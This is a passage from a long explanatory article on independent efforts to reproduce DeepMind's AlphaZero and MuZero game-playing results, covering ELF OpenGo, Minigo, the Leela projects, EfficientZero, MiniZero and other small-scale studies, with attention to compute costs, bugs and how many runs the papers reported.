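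The public release also let outsiders correct Facebook. The original announcement gave a score of 200–0 against Leela Zero. Leela Zero's developers noticed a problem, and Tian and Zitnick found that their setup had given Leela Zero less time per move than they intended. They replayed the match with equal time and corrected the score to 198–2 the next day. In the Stockfish dispute, by contrast, DeepMind took a year to publish a match under different conditions.

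### Minigo

Minigo began as an independent project by Go enthusiasts, with computing power from Google but no involvement from DeepMind's team. According to its documentation, it grew out of an earlier program by Brian Lee that copied the original AlphaGo. *Minigo* (2019) reports that the finished program trained from scratch in ten days on 800 Cloud TPUs and could then play evenly against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

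Those ten days cover only the last run, which followed more than a year of earlier attempts recorded in the team's log, *Results*, beginning in November 2017 on a small 9×9 board. In the first full-size run, the developers found mistakes in how the network normalised its internal signals and a learning-rate schedule that was wrong by a factor of ten (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights). They stopped the next run after finding that a data-handling bug had left the network learning "effectively noise". In spring 2018 another run stalled, and its value predictions on games held back for testing became worse than chance.

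The first large TPU run, in July 2018, used about 600 Cloud TPUs for two weeks, or roughly 8,000 TPU-days, as much as the final run. Its program won every game against the professionals who tried it but could not beat the best Leela Zero network. The developers fixed several known problems and trained again at a similar scale, with 22 million games. The new program was better, but still weaker than Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

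Much of what was missing was the value the search gives a move before trying it. A program could treat an untried move as a loss, as a draw, or as equal in value to the current position. DeepMind's papers set the starting value at 0 and scored games from −1 to +1, which suggests a draw. But Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, explained in the forum thread with Laskos and colleagues that the search used a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, so an untried move counted as a loss. DeepMind's pseudocode also contained the correct number, but a reader who assumed the wrong scale would still misunderstand it.

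For example, suppose a position has had 100 visits and c = 1. The favourite move has 60 of the visits and a network probability of 0.5, so its exploration bonus is 0.5 × 10 / 61 = 0.08. An untried move has a probability of 0.02, so its bonus is 0.02 × 10 / 1 = 0.20. The position and the favourite move both have an average value of 0.8 for the winning side and 0.2 for the losing side. The search tries the untried move if its score is higher than the favourite's.

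| Starting value of an untried move | Winning side (favourite scores 0.88) | Losing side (favourite scores 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (0) | 0.20: ignored | 0.20: ignored |
| Draw (0.5) | 0.70: ignored | 0.70: tried |
| Same as the position | 1.00: tried | 0.40: tried |

Minigo's developers had mostly used the position's own value, which makes both sides search broadly. In September 2018 they tested the draw setting. The losing side wasted simulations on every legal move while the winning side concentrated on one, and training became so unstable that they stopped after three days. They had dismissed the loss setting because it makes the search follow one line very deeply before considering another, which seemed to defeat the algorithm's purpose. During a later run, they read on Leela Chess Zero's forum that DeepMind had used the loss setting. After they switched to it, the program became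 much stronger and could consistently read ladders for the first time.

The log also records that Minigo's developers were shocked at how well their first program learned when parts of its code were "absolutely wrong". A rebuilt agent can evidently play well without matching the original, so its strength does not show that its developers understood the paper correctly. Matches between versions of the same program can also mislead. The developers were at first unsure whether the new version was better or was just beating its predecessor with ladders that the older program couldn't read. They settled the question by playing it against outside programs.

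### Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero

The two Leela projects generated their training games on volunteers' computers instead of in a data centre. The games do not depend on each other, so thousands of them can run on separate machines. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a volunteer's program downloads the latest network from a central server, plays games against itself and uploads them. In the early version of Leela Chess Zero, the project trained a new network after several tens of thousands of games and sent it to the volunteers if it beat the old one (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019, *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*). Volunteers without a good graphics card could use free GPU time on Google Colab.

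The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in 2017, and by April 2018 it was the strongest public Go program. ELF OpenGo's prototype still beat it by 980 games to 18 at equal time, a gap of about 700 Elo points. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, Leela Zero took more than a year to reach the top level. According to the Minigo log, Leela Zero began adding ELF OpenGo's much stronger games to its training data. From then on it was no longer an independent replication, because part of its skill came from Facebook's 2,000 GPUs.

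Leela Chess Zero adapted the Go program to chess. Tanksley and Wunsch date its first win over a grandmaster to April 2018. It probably won a single game, not a match, since the report they cite is headlined "GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero". Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) says that the project had not produced a stronger network in almost six months, and contributors were beginning to leave.

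One cause was a misleading sentence in the 2017 preprint. A self-play program sometimes has to choose moves at random, or it would keep playing the same game. Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero picked training moves in proportion to their visit counts, without mentioning any limit, so Leela Chess Zero did this for the whole game. If the best move has 90% of the visits, the program plays something else one time in ten, and over 40 endgame moves it is almost certain to do so at least once. A player with a small advantage in a drawn endgame therefore often won because the opponent made a random blunder. Pascutto explained that the network had learned from such games that theoretically drawn endgames were winnable.

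AlphaZero stopped choosing at random after 30 moves, 15 by each player. The journal paper's main description of training still omitted this, but the pseudocode included it. In *Alphazero news*, a forum user named crem noticed the discrepancy, and Lai confirmed that the pseudocode was right.

The journal paper also showed that DeepMind's exploration constant was about half the 5 that Leela Chess Zero had been using. After less than two weeks of experiments, its developers concluded that "AlphaZero parameters are good". They lowered the learning rate on 19 December, which produced an immediate gain, and entered a new network in the TCEC's top division. The lower learning rate would probably have helped anyway, so the gain cannot be credited to DeepMind's disclosures alone. By early January Leela Chess Zero was in second place after 25 of 42 rounds, and in February 2019 it won the TCEC Cup,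 a separate knockout event.

Independent organisers set the conditions, and the developers of Leela's opponents prepared their own programs. AlphaZero never had such a test. Leela's results make it very likely that AlphaZero's approach can compete with the best conventional chess programs, though they cannot confirm the score of 155–6. In December 2018 Laskos estimated that Leela still needed about two and a half times AlphaZero's hardware advantage over Stockfish to get similar results.

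### Was AlphaZero reproducible?

Tian and colleagues call the original approach "very difficult, if not impossible" to reproduce for most of the research community, because of the computing required and the lack of code and trained networks. Facebook AI Research (2019) acknowledged that most researchers could not repeat the training even with the team's code, so it also released the 20 million training games and 1,500 intermediate networks. Others could then study the learning process or train on the games without generating them.

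Tanksley and Wunsch are more optimistic. They accept that DeepMind had commercial reasons to withhold its code, but argue that its papers contained enough detail for determined outsiders to rebuild the system. They also consider success without the original code better evidence, because it "leaves no question" that the method works. This is reasonable, since separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same hidden error.

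These positions are compatible because Tian and colleagues describe what a typical laboratory could do alone, while Tanksley and Wunsch describe what a large community could do together. An ordinary university group had access to neither Facebook's 2,000 GPUs nor a year of donated computing. However, the computation required fell quickly. By mid-2019 another Go program, KataGo, had matched ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*.

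Tanksley and Wunsch are right that the replications showed that the method works, but they overstate how much else was confirmed. The replicators were not fully independent, because they exchanged fixes, Leela Zero trained on Facebook's games, and Minigo and Leela Chess Zero improved after their developers learned what DeepMind had done. Nobody tested whether 5,000 first-generation TPUs could produce a champion chess program in nine hours. ELF OpenGo and Minigo covered only Go, while one of the main claims about AlphaZero was that the same algorithm could learn three games with almost no changes. The Leela projects give this claim some support, since *Road to Perfection* (2021), a paper on chess endgames, describes Leela Chess Zero as an adaptation of Leela Zero.

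AlphaZero's fame made much of this possible. Top professionals agreed to play against Facebook's program, and a DeepMind researcher answered technical questions on a hobbyist forum. The volunteers also wanted to see their program win. Contributions to Leela Chess Zero fell when it stopped improving and recovered when a stronger network appeared before the TCEC deadline. A project to check an obscure agent, or to run the same experiment ten times to measure how much the results vary, would probably have attracted far fewer people.

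The games helped at least as much. The original AlphaGo first learned from a large collection of human games, and Tanksley and Wunsch report that attempts to copy it failed, partly because outsiders had trouble getting the data. AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules, which are public and exact, so every volunteer's computer could generate valid training data. Applying the rules also takes almost no computing time. ELF OpenGo's rules engine took about a millionth of a second per move, while the search took about a second.

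Chess also gave replicators a reliable way to measure progress, because strong conventional programs and regular tournaments already existed. Progress was harder to measure in Go. Minigo's developers tried a public server for Go programs but found its ratings of limited use, because there was a large gap between the weak and strong players, and many of the strong ones were versions of Leela Zero with much the same style. By then the developers had rebuilt most of AlphaZero but still had trouble telling whether their program was getting better.

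## EfficientZero and MuZero on a few graphics cards

Outsiders have built smaller versions of MuZero, though it does not seem to have attracted a volunteer effort like the Leela projects. In 2021 a university team released EfficientZero, which learns an Atari game in seven hours on four GPUs, and other groups wrote open implementations that run on similar hardware. These programs show that MuZero's method works outside DeepMind, but none of them repeated its training at full scale, and nobody seems to have published a replication of its Atari or board-game scores.

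### How EfficientZero learns from two hours of play

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, tested EfficientZero on the Atari 100k benchmark, which limits an agent to 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. That is 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, per game. MuZero had 50,000 times as many frames. The team's own version of MuZero Reanalyze averaged 56% of the human score with the same two hours of play. EfficientZero adds three things to that program.

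The consistency loss gives the learned model more to learn from. MuZero trains its dynamics function only on rewards, values and move probabilities, and in many games rewards are rare. But the recorded play also contains the next screen. EfficientZero turns that screen into a hidden state with the representation function, and trains the dynamics function to predict the same state:

consistency error = −cos(P₂(P₁(ŝₜ₊ₖ)), P₁(sₜ₊ₖ))

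Here ŝ is the predicted hidden state, s is the state computed from the real screen, and P₁ and P₂ are small extra networks. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Training treats the real state as fixed and moves the prediction towards it, for up to five steps ahead. To see the effect of this consistency loss, the team trained another network to turn hidden states back into pictures. That network could redraw the current screen with or without the loss, but it could redraw the basic contents of the predicted screens only with it.

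EfficientZero uses a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) to predict the running total of rewards, called the value prefix, instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, a player who stands still will clearly lose the point, but it is hard to predict on which frame. If the player loses it on the fourth step and the model predicts the fifth, the model is wrong at two steps, but its total of −1 over five steps is right, and the search uses only the total. On a fixed set of Pong data, this method fitted the training examples less closely than MuZero's but made much smaller errors on new ones.

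The off-policy correction deals with old data. An earlier and weaker version of the agent earned the recorded rewards in a value target, so EfficientZero uses fewer of them as a recording ages:

number of recorded rewards = 5 − ⌊age / 30,000⌋, with a minimum of 1

EfficientZero uses fewer rewards from older recordings, measuring age in training updates. A new recording supplies five rewards, and one that is 70,000 updates old supplies three. A new search with the current network estimates the value of all later rewards.

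Ye and colleagues removed each addition in turn to see how much it mattered. The scores are percentages of the human tester's score.

| Version | Mean of 26 games | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without the value prefix | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without the off-policy correction | 147.5% | 83.6% |
| Without the consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| The team's version of MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |

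The EfficientZero paper's abstract reports a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0%, but the text of its results section gives 190.4% and 116.0%. Recalculating from the scores for each game produces the abstract's figures. By either pair, EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human tester on both mean and median after two hours of play. It beat the human in 14 of the 26 games. In Private Eye, it scored 97 points and the human scored 69,571.

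### What a run costs

One EfficientZero run takes 28 GPU-hours. A full MuZero run would take between 67 and 160 days on one V100, which is 57 to 137 times as much GPU time if the GPUs are comparable. Ye and colleagues overstate the difference by saying that MuZero used 64 TPUs per Atari game, while Schrittwieser and colleagues list 40.

Little of the saving comes from playing fewer games. EfficientZero's self-play needs only 5 million calls to the learned model, compared with MuZero's 250 billion, but its training also makes 120,000 updates with 256 samples each and searches old positions again for nearly all of those samples. If each sample needs new searches at six positions for the policy and another six for the value, that adds about 18 billion calls, only 14 times fewer than MuZero made. The rest of the saving comes from a much smaller network. Its dynamics function has one residual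 block instead of 16 and keeps 64 numbers at each grid point instead of 256, so its main layers need less than 1% of the arithmetic. An agent that learns from little data can therefore still need a lot of computation to train, because it may compensate by processing that data much more intensively.

The seven hours and the two months also come from different experiments. EfficientZero tests whether a MuZero-style agent can learn from very little data. MuZero's headline scores measure how well an agent plays after 20 billion frames, so even a perfect reproduction of EfficientZero would not check those scores.

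### Three runs per game

Ye and colleagues trained EfficientZero three times on each game and tested each trained agent on 32 episodes. Their appendix lists the score of every run, so readers can work out what they would have reported with only one run per game.

| Runs used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First run of each game | 192% | 116% |
| Second run of each game | 199% | 91% |
| Third run of each game | 192% | 109% |

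The mean hardly changes, but the median in the second row is below the human score because of one game, Up N Down. The human tester scored 11,693, two of the runs scored over 20,000, and the other scored 8,096. If one picks a run at random for each game, the low Up N Down run comes up a third of the time and brings the median below 100%, so the claim of a superhuman median depended partly on luck. The first row may also explain why the headline figures are inconsistent. Its median is exactly the 116.0% in the text, which may date from a draft with one run per game.

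The mean is steadier, but one very high score can raise it a lot. EfficientZero scored 14 times as much as the human in Breakout, and without that game its mean drops from 194% to 145%.

Three runs can also miss part of the range of possible scores. In Asterix, the three runs scored between 15,031 and 43,220, but the full agent scored 6,219 in a smaller experiment in the same paper. That experiment used 100,000 updates instead of 120,000, which may account for some of the gap.

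Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues used this benchmark in 2021 for a case study of how using few runs distorts results. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) reprints the case study's scores for three earlier agents, each based on 100 new runs. The table compares these with the scores that Ye and colleagues took from the original papers.

| Agent | Mean as first published | Mean of 100 runs | Median as first published | Median of 100 runs |
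|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURL | 38% | 26% | 18% | 9% |
| DrQ | 36% | 47% | 27% | 31% |
| SPR | 70% | 62% | 42% | 40% |

CURL's median fell by almost half. CURL's published mean was slightly better than DrQ's, but with 100 runs DrQ is far ahead. Some of these changes may come from differences in settings or testing rather than chance.

The case study recommends reporting a range instead of a single number. One way to get a range is the stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of runs for each game from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average each time. Ye and colleagues did this, and EfficientZero remained clearly ahead of the earlier agents. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap between SPR's 62% or 70% and EfficientZero's 194%, so that part of their claim is safe.

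But the bootstrap can only resample existing runs. If training fails badly one time in ten, a set of three runs will contain no failure 73% of the time, and the calculated range will then exclude failures too. Three runs are still common. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses three for each of 56 Atari environments and resamples them 50,000 times. The resampling measures the spread among those 168 runs very precisely but adds no information beyond them.

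EfficientZero's 78 runs, three per game, took about 91 GPU-days, or 23 days on four GPUs. At 100 runs per game, the same four GPUs would need about two years. Partly because of this computing time, later researchers tend to copy published scores. Micheli and colleagues compared their agent, IRIS, with EfficientZero's published three-run averages instead of training EfficientZero again. IRIS does not use search, which they note adds computation and complicated code. Any error or luck in the original scores carries over into such comparisons.

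### Open versions of MuZero

The first widely used open version of MuZero was muzero-general, which Werner Duvaud and Aurèle Hainaut released in 2019. Ye and colleagues wrote that the existing implementations could handle only simple tasks such as CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. But the paper on MiniZero, a later system, lists both board games and Atari among the uses of muzero-general. Neither source gives an Atari score for it, so there is no sign that it came near DeepMind's results.

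Wang (2022) wrote *MooZi*, another implementation of MuZero, for a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, arguing that DeepMind's pseudocode was not enough to reproduce the full algorithm. MooZi learned the board game Breakthrough and several games in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. It did better in MinAtar than two standard agents that do not plan, but these games are too simple to compare with those MuZero played.

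DeepMind released a search library called mctx, which includes the search from Gumbel MuZero, a later variant that works with very few simulations. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (Unverzagt, 2023) points out that the public code covers the tree search. Users still have to supply the networks, the training procedure and the computing power. The library removes one source of bugs, but it has no Atari or chess scores to compare with MuZero's.

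*LightZero* (Niu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) put nine algorithms, including AlphaZero, MuZero and EfficientZero, into one toolkit and compared them with each other, without trying to match DeepMind's scores. It is also a partial independent test of EfficientZero. Adding the consistency loss to MuZero improved results in five of six Atari games and made little difference in the sixth, Ms. Pac-Man. The benefit of the value prefix was less consistent. With it, the agent did better in Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, about the same in the other four games, and much worse in some tasks where rewards are rare.

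Ye and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite for two of these cases. They found the value prefix useful in Pong, where rewards are rare, but in Ms. Pac-Man their agent scored higher without it (1,475 against 1,281). That difference could easily be chance, since their three runs of the full agent ranged from 1,175 to 1,465.

In *MiniZero*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) came closest to repeating the Atari experiment. They trained agents on all 57 games using one machine with four GTX 1080 Ti cards, a consumer GPU from 2017. With 50 simulations per move, as in the original experiment, their MuZero agents reached a mean of 485% of the human score, compared with DeepMind's 4,999%.

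Wu and colleagues report training on 15 million frames, but their settings (300 rounds of 250 sequences with 200 moves each) produce 15 million moves. That would be 60 million frames if the agent acts on every fourth frame, as MuZero did. Either figure is a tiny fraction of 20 billion. The table compares raw scores in four games.

| Game | Human tester | EfficientZero (100,000 moves) | MiniZero (15 million moves) | MuZero (5 billion moves) |
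|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 31 | 414 | 413 | 864 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 1,281 | 4,705 | 243,401 |
| Q\*bert | 13,455 | 13,782 | 16,655 | 72,276 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,100 | 6,094 | 999,977 |

The small versions score below human level in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, while MuZero scores far above it. An outsider could not have predicted MuZero's scores from those of the small versions.

Wu and colleagues report that their results on seven games nearly matched those in the MuZero paper: Boxing, Enduro, Freeway, Hero, Pong, Private Eye and Solaris. They suggest using these games to check new implementations with little compute. The games are a sensible choice for catching bugs, but the matching results are weak evidence about MuZero's strength. Boxing and Pong have maximum scores of 100 and 21, which many agents approach, and in Private Eye MiniZero's score is only 17% of the way from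 random play to the human tester's score. The team also trained only one agent per game and setting.

MiniZero shows how training can use less compute. An ordinary search with two simulations per move gives the agent very little information. Gumbel MuZero instead samples a few candidate moves, divides the simulations among them and repeatedly drops the worse half. In Othello, a round of AlphaZero training took 379 seconds with 200 simulations per move, and 23 seconds with two simulations and the Gumbel method. After the same total training time, the two agents were about equally strong.

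More search can lower the score. In the shooting game Phoenix, MuZero with 50 simulations learned to hide at the left edge of the screen, where the boss could not hit it, and scored 3,837. The Gumbel version with two simulations strayed into the line of fire, learned how to attack the boss and scored 20,722. A replicator who changes the search budget may therefore change the agent's style of play as well as its strength.

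Wu and colleagues also published all their trained models, so anyone can examine MuZero-style agents for 57 Atari games without training them. However, these are not the agents that DeepMind described in *Nature*.

### Bugs, slow training and small budgets

Released code is little help to someone who cannot afford a proper run. In *Remaking EfficientZero (as best I can)*, Cunningham describes rebuilding the agent as a hobby project, using the papers, DeepMind's pseudocode, muzero-general and the original EfficientZero code. The new version worked on CartPole but learned little on Atari, and Cunningham could not tell whether the cause was an error or too little training. Ten hours on Google Colab, a service that rents out GPUs, produced about 100,000 steps of play but only a small fraction of the original's training updates.

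Some bugs were hard to find even without this problem. One made the program stop after several hours with no error message. Cunningham suspected a memory fault and spent days on it before finding the cause, a single wrong function call that ended the program before it could print the error.

In the comments, a reader who ran a small robotics company asked whether anyone had replicated EfficientZero, because they had hesitated to invest in it without knowing. Cunningham had searched and found no replication. A proper evaluation would take about a week on four GPUs with 20 gigabytes of memory each, which is consistent with one seven-hour run for each of 26 games. Cunningham expected to need the GPUs for a couple of months, mostly for debugging. The published run time therefore understates the GPU time a replicator needs, because it excludes debugging.

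Small teams still had this problem in 2026. *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) adapted MuZero to Skyjo, a card game with hidden cards, by also training the network to predict who will win and in what order the players will finish. Haile calls access to compute "a hard constraint on experimental velocity". On the university's teaching machines, with NVIDIA T4 GPUs, the planned 2,000 rounds of training would have taken 20 days per model.

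Machines with H100s ran the training only 1.25 times as fast as machines with T4s, although an H100 has about 15 times the peak speed of a T4. The bottleneck was probably the search and the game, which run largely on CPUs. The estimates of MuZero's training time on newer chips could be too low for the same reason.

The amount of training also affected what Haile could conclude. In matches of 1,000 games against ordinary MuZero, the new version won 36% after 125 rounds of training, 42% after 250, 67% after 500 and 75% after 1,000. A researcher with enough computing time for only 250 rounds, or two and a half days on the T4 machines, would have concluded that the idea made MuZero worse.

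Haile calculates that the final result would have had a probability of less than 10⁻⁵⁰ if the two models were equally strong. This is convincing evidence that the two trained networks differ in strength, but weaker evidence that the new method would win again after another pair of training runs, because Haile appears to have trained each version only once. Ye and colleagues retrained their model with individual parts removed. Haile did not have time to do this and instead switched off one part of the finished network, which shows that the network relies on that part but not that a network trained without it would be worse.

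### The missing full-scale replication

None of these projects tested MuZero's original results. EfficientZero used a fifty-thousandth of MuZero's data, and MiniZero's 57-game experiment used less than a hundredth. The board game results have been checked even less. MiniZero covers Othello and 9×9 Go, but not chess, shogi or full-size Go. Unverzagt wrote a version of MuZero in Java and tested it on Tic-Tac-Toe, but lists as a limitation that the work does not show this version can reproduce the original results.

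Several teams wrote their own code and got agents that learn, which is good evidence that planning with a learned model works. Their results do not show how strong the full-size agent is.

Cost explains only part of this gap. Repeating all 57 Atari games, or any of the board games, would still be a large project, but repeating one well-chosen Atari game would be informative. Ms. Pac-Man is probably the best choice, because MuZero's lead over R2D2 there was much larger than the variation between DeepMind's runs. One new run near MuZero's average of 210,000 would strongly support the published result, and a bug-free run near R2D2's 42,000 would cast serious doubt on it. The run would take 17 to 40 days on four V100s if the work divides evenly among them. Ye and colleagues needed about as long on four GPUs for EfficientZero's 78 runs, so a university group could afford it. It would produce no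 new method and probably no surprising result, which may be why nobody seems to have done it.

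## Low-cost tests of what learned models can do

MuZero's scores are expensive to check, but researchers can more cheaply test the general claim behind them, that an agent can learn a model good enough to plan with. They can do this with small agents or by changing how an agent searches. Three teams, one of them inside DeepMind, did so between 2020 and 2024. They found that MuZero's networks are most reliable in situations like those the agent meets in its own recent play, and much less reliable elsewhere. In 2026 an independent researcher repeated a result for a newer planning agent, LeWorldModel, with $24 of GPU time. Evaluating the agent was harder than training it, because the paper and the code described two different tests, and the same trained network passed 14% of one and 84% of the other.

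### Changing the search inside DeepMind

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) studied which parts of MuZero's planning matter. Their sample sizes imply more than 1,000 training runs, mostly ten per setting. The eight tasks were two Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man and Hero), a simplified Pac-Man with changing mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go and three physics simulations. In the simulations, the agent makes a cheetah run, makes a humanoid stand, or swings up and balances a double pendulum called Acrobot.

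Researchers switched MuZero's search on and off separately for choosing moves during training, producing training targets, and choosing moves in the final test. On a scale where an untrained network scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%, an agent that looked only one step ahead had a median score of 47%. Using full search only to produce training targets raised the median to 69%, and using it only to choose training moves raised it to 67%. Using it for both raised the median to 90%, even though the agent played the final test without search.

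The table shows how much each task depended on planning. The last two columns come from separate experiments, in which the team varied the search depth during training and the number of simulations during testing.

| Task | Score without search in the test | Deeper search in training | More search in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 33% | Helped | Helped |
| 9×9 Go | 56% | Helped | Not tested |
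| Sokoban | 88% | Helped | Helped |
| Humanoid | 88% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 93% | Helped | No clear effect |
| Cheetah | 95% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Minipacman | 97% | Hurt | Hurt |
| Hero | 100% | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Agents needed search during testing to come near the full score only in Acrobot and Go. Even in Go, agents that looked just two moves ahead during training learned reasonably well. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular tasks may not test sophisticated planning. If so, a high score on them is weak evidence that the learned model is useful for making long plans.

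The team also replaced the learned model with the real simulator, whose predictions are always right. With 25 or more simulations per move, the median gain was only about two percentage points. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, the score more than doubled with 625 simulations. But the simulator tracks things the agent can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible, so this gain probably overstates what a better learned model could achieve.

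Performance collapsed when the team switched to breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn and ignores the network's move probabilities. This happened even with the real simulator, so accurate predictions were not enough on their own. The remaining error came from the value network, which gave poor estimates for positions that follow unlikely moves. Normal MuZero rarely has this problem because its search seldom tries those moves.

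Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind also used a scaled-down MuZero in their experiments. For Atari, they used four V100 GPUs, 1,024 CPU processes and a much smaller network. Their ten Ms. Pac-Man agents scored between about 42,000 and 51,000, much closer to R2D2's score than to the original MuZero's. Because the network was so much smaller, this is not a failed replication, and a low score from an outsider's reduced version would not count against the original claim either.

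### Measuring the model on unfamiliar actions

A team at Delft and Leiden measured the model's predictions directly. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. They used public code, including EfficientZero's with its improvements removed. A Cart Pole agent took three hours on eight CPUs and a Lunar Lander agent took 20. Each Breakout agent took about 40 hours on two GPUs, so 20 of them would need 67 GPU-days, about the lowest estimate for a single full-size MuZero run. (The paper's list of settings gives only ten random seeds for Breakout, which would halve this.)

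To test a model, the researchers take a real state and a sequence of h actions, and compare the rewards the game gives with the rewards the model predicts:

error = |(r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁) − (u₀ + γu₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹uₕ₋₁)|

Here r is a real reward, u is a predicted one and γ is the discount. In Cart Pole, the agent earns a point for every step the pole stays up. If the pole falls after five steps of an eight-action sequence but the model predicts that it stays up for all eight, the error is about 3. To test a whole policy, the researchers average the difference over many action sequences that the policy would choose.

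The researchers first tested the model on the policy that had produced its training data. The model's errors were close to zero for the next step or two and grew as it predicted further ahead, even though they never tested it beyond the number of steps it had predicted in training (ten, or five in Breakout).

Next they tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two tasks, or 256 sequences per state in each task. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable and its data less varied.

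Finally, they saved copies of each agent at different stages of training and tested each copy's model on the policies of the other copies. Every model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that the same agent learned later. These errors are a problem for planning, since a search cannot find a better policy if the model assigns that policy the wrong value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

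He and colleagues then tested whether the model could support a search without the other networks. They gave all moves equal probability and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout this search failed completely, and in Cart Pole it did far worse than the same search with the real simulator. When they restored the network's move probabilities, planning did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

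This planning test is harsher than MuZero's normal use. In Lunar Lander, the model had to predict up to 128 steps ahead after training on only ten. With its ordinary search, which includes the value network, MuZero did better than its unaided policy throughout training, so planning still helped. The results suggest that the move probabilities both save time and keep the search where the model is accurate. Hamrick and colleagues had traced a similar failure to the value network, so at least two of MuZero's learned parts are unreliable for unusual actions.

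### Errors deeper in the search

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) asked how MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model. They trained small agents for 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong on a machine with four GPUs. They also trained a decoder to turn hidden states back into pictures, as Ye and colleagues had done for EfficientZero.

The decoded Go and Gomoku boards were accurate a few moves ahead but blurry by 20 moves. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects, and the decoder could not show Breakout's ball even for the current screen. In Gomoku, the search tree also contained impossible positions, because MuZero does not check the rules inside the tree. Some branches placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after one side had won. The predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past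 the end of the game, which limited the harm from these branches.

The researchers' main explanation is that the search averages many predictions. Suppose a position's true value is 0.5 and the network predicts 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6 along one line of play. Each prediction is wrong by 0.1 or 0.2, but their average is exactly right. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 steps reduced the error considerably. In Pong it made no difference, apparently because the predictions were all too high or all too low.

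When Guei and colleagues gave the agents more search, the Go and Gomoku agents kept improving, and the Pong agent stayed at its near-perfect score. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the agents used thousands of simulations per move, possibly because errors deep in the tree built up faster than averaging could remove them.

But averaging can only be part of the answer. The team measured its effect along moves from recorded games, the kind for which He and colleagues found the model most accurate. The errors may not cancel in branches the agent would seldom play. The Ms. Pac-Man agent also scored 4,529, below the human tester's 6,952, so its behaviour cannot explain superhuman play in that game.

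### Do small-scale findings apply to the original?

The agents in these studies differ greatly in size and strength. The table compares their versions of Ms. Pac-Man.

| Agent | Residual blocks in the dynamics function | Simulations per move in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MuZero | 16 | 50 | 210,060 (average of ten runs) |
| Hamrick and colleagues | 5 | 50 | 45,347 (median of ten runs) |
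| Guei and colleagues | 2 | 18 | 4,529 (one run) |

Some findings hold across these sizes. In Ms. Pac-Man, Hamrick and colleagues found no clear gain from using up to 625 simulations per move, and Guei and colleagues found that performance declined with many more. In Go, extra search helped both the small agent and DeepMind's original.

The original MuZero may also make larger errors about unusual actions, because it too learned only from its own games, which contain few examples of them. More training might not fix this, since He and colleagues found that the pattern became clearer as training went on.

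Nobody can tell from the small agents whether the original agent's errors were large enough to affect its play. The original agent saw 20 billion frames per game, so even its rare actions appeared many times, and its network was far larger than a Cart Pole network with 16 units per layer. He and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to models with extra training objectives, such as EfficientZero's consistency loss.

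Anyone with the unreleased weights could answer this with little compute, since testing 256 four-step sequences from each of 1,000 Breakout states takes only about a million calls to the model.

### Repeating LeWorldModel for $24

The team behind LeWorldModel did release its weights, along with code and data. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe an agent that learns from recordings of pictures and actions, without any rewards. Its network has about 15 million weights and trains on one GPU in a few hours. An encoder turns a picture o into a short list of numbers z, and a predictor estimates the next list from the current one and an action a:

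zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

The first part of the loss is the prediction error. The encoder could minimize this part alone by giving every picture the same numbers, which would make prediction trivial and the result useless. The second part, SIGReg, prevents this by pushing the numbers in each batch, Z, towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction. The constant λ sets the weight of SIGReg.

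LeWorldModel plans by repeated sampling rather than tree search. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the program samples action sequences at random and predicts where each one leads. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, samples new ones similar to them and repeats. According to the *LeWorldModel* project page, a plan takes about one second, compared with 47 seconds for the competing model DINO-WM.

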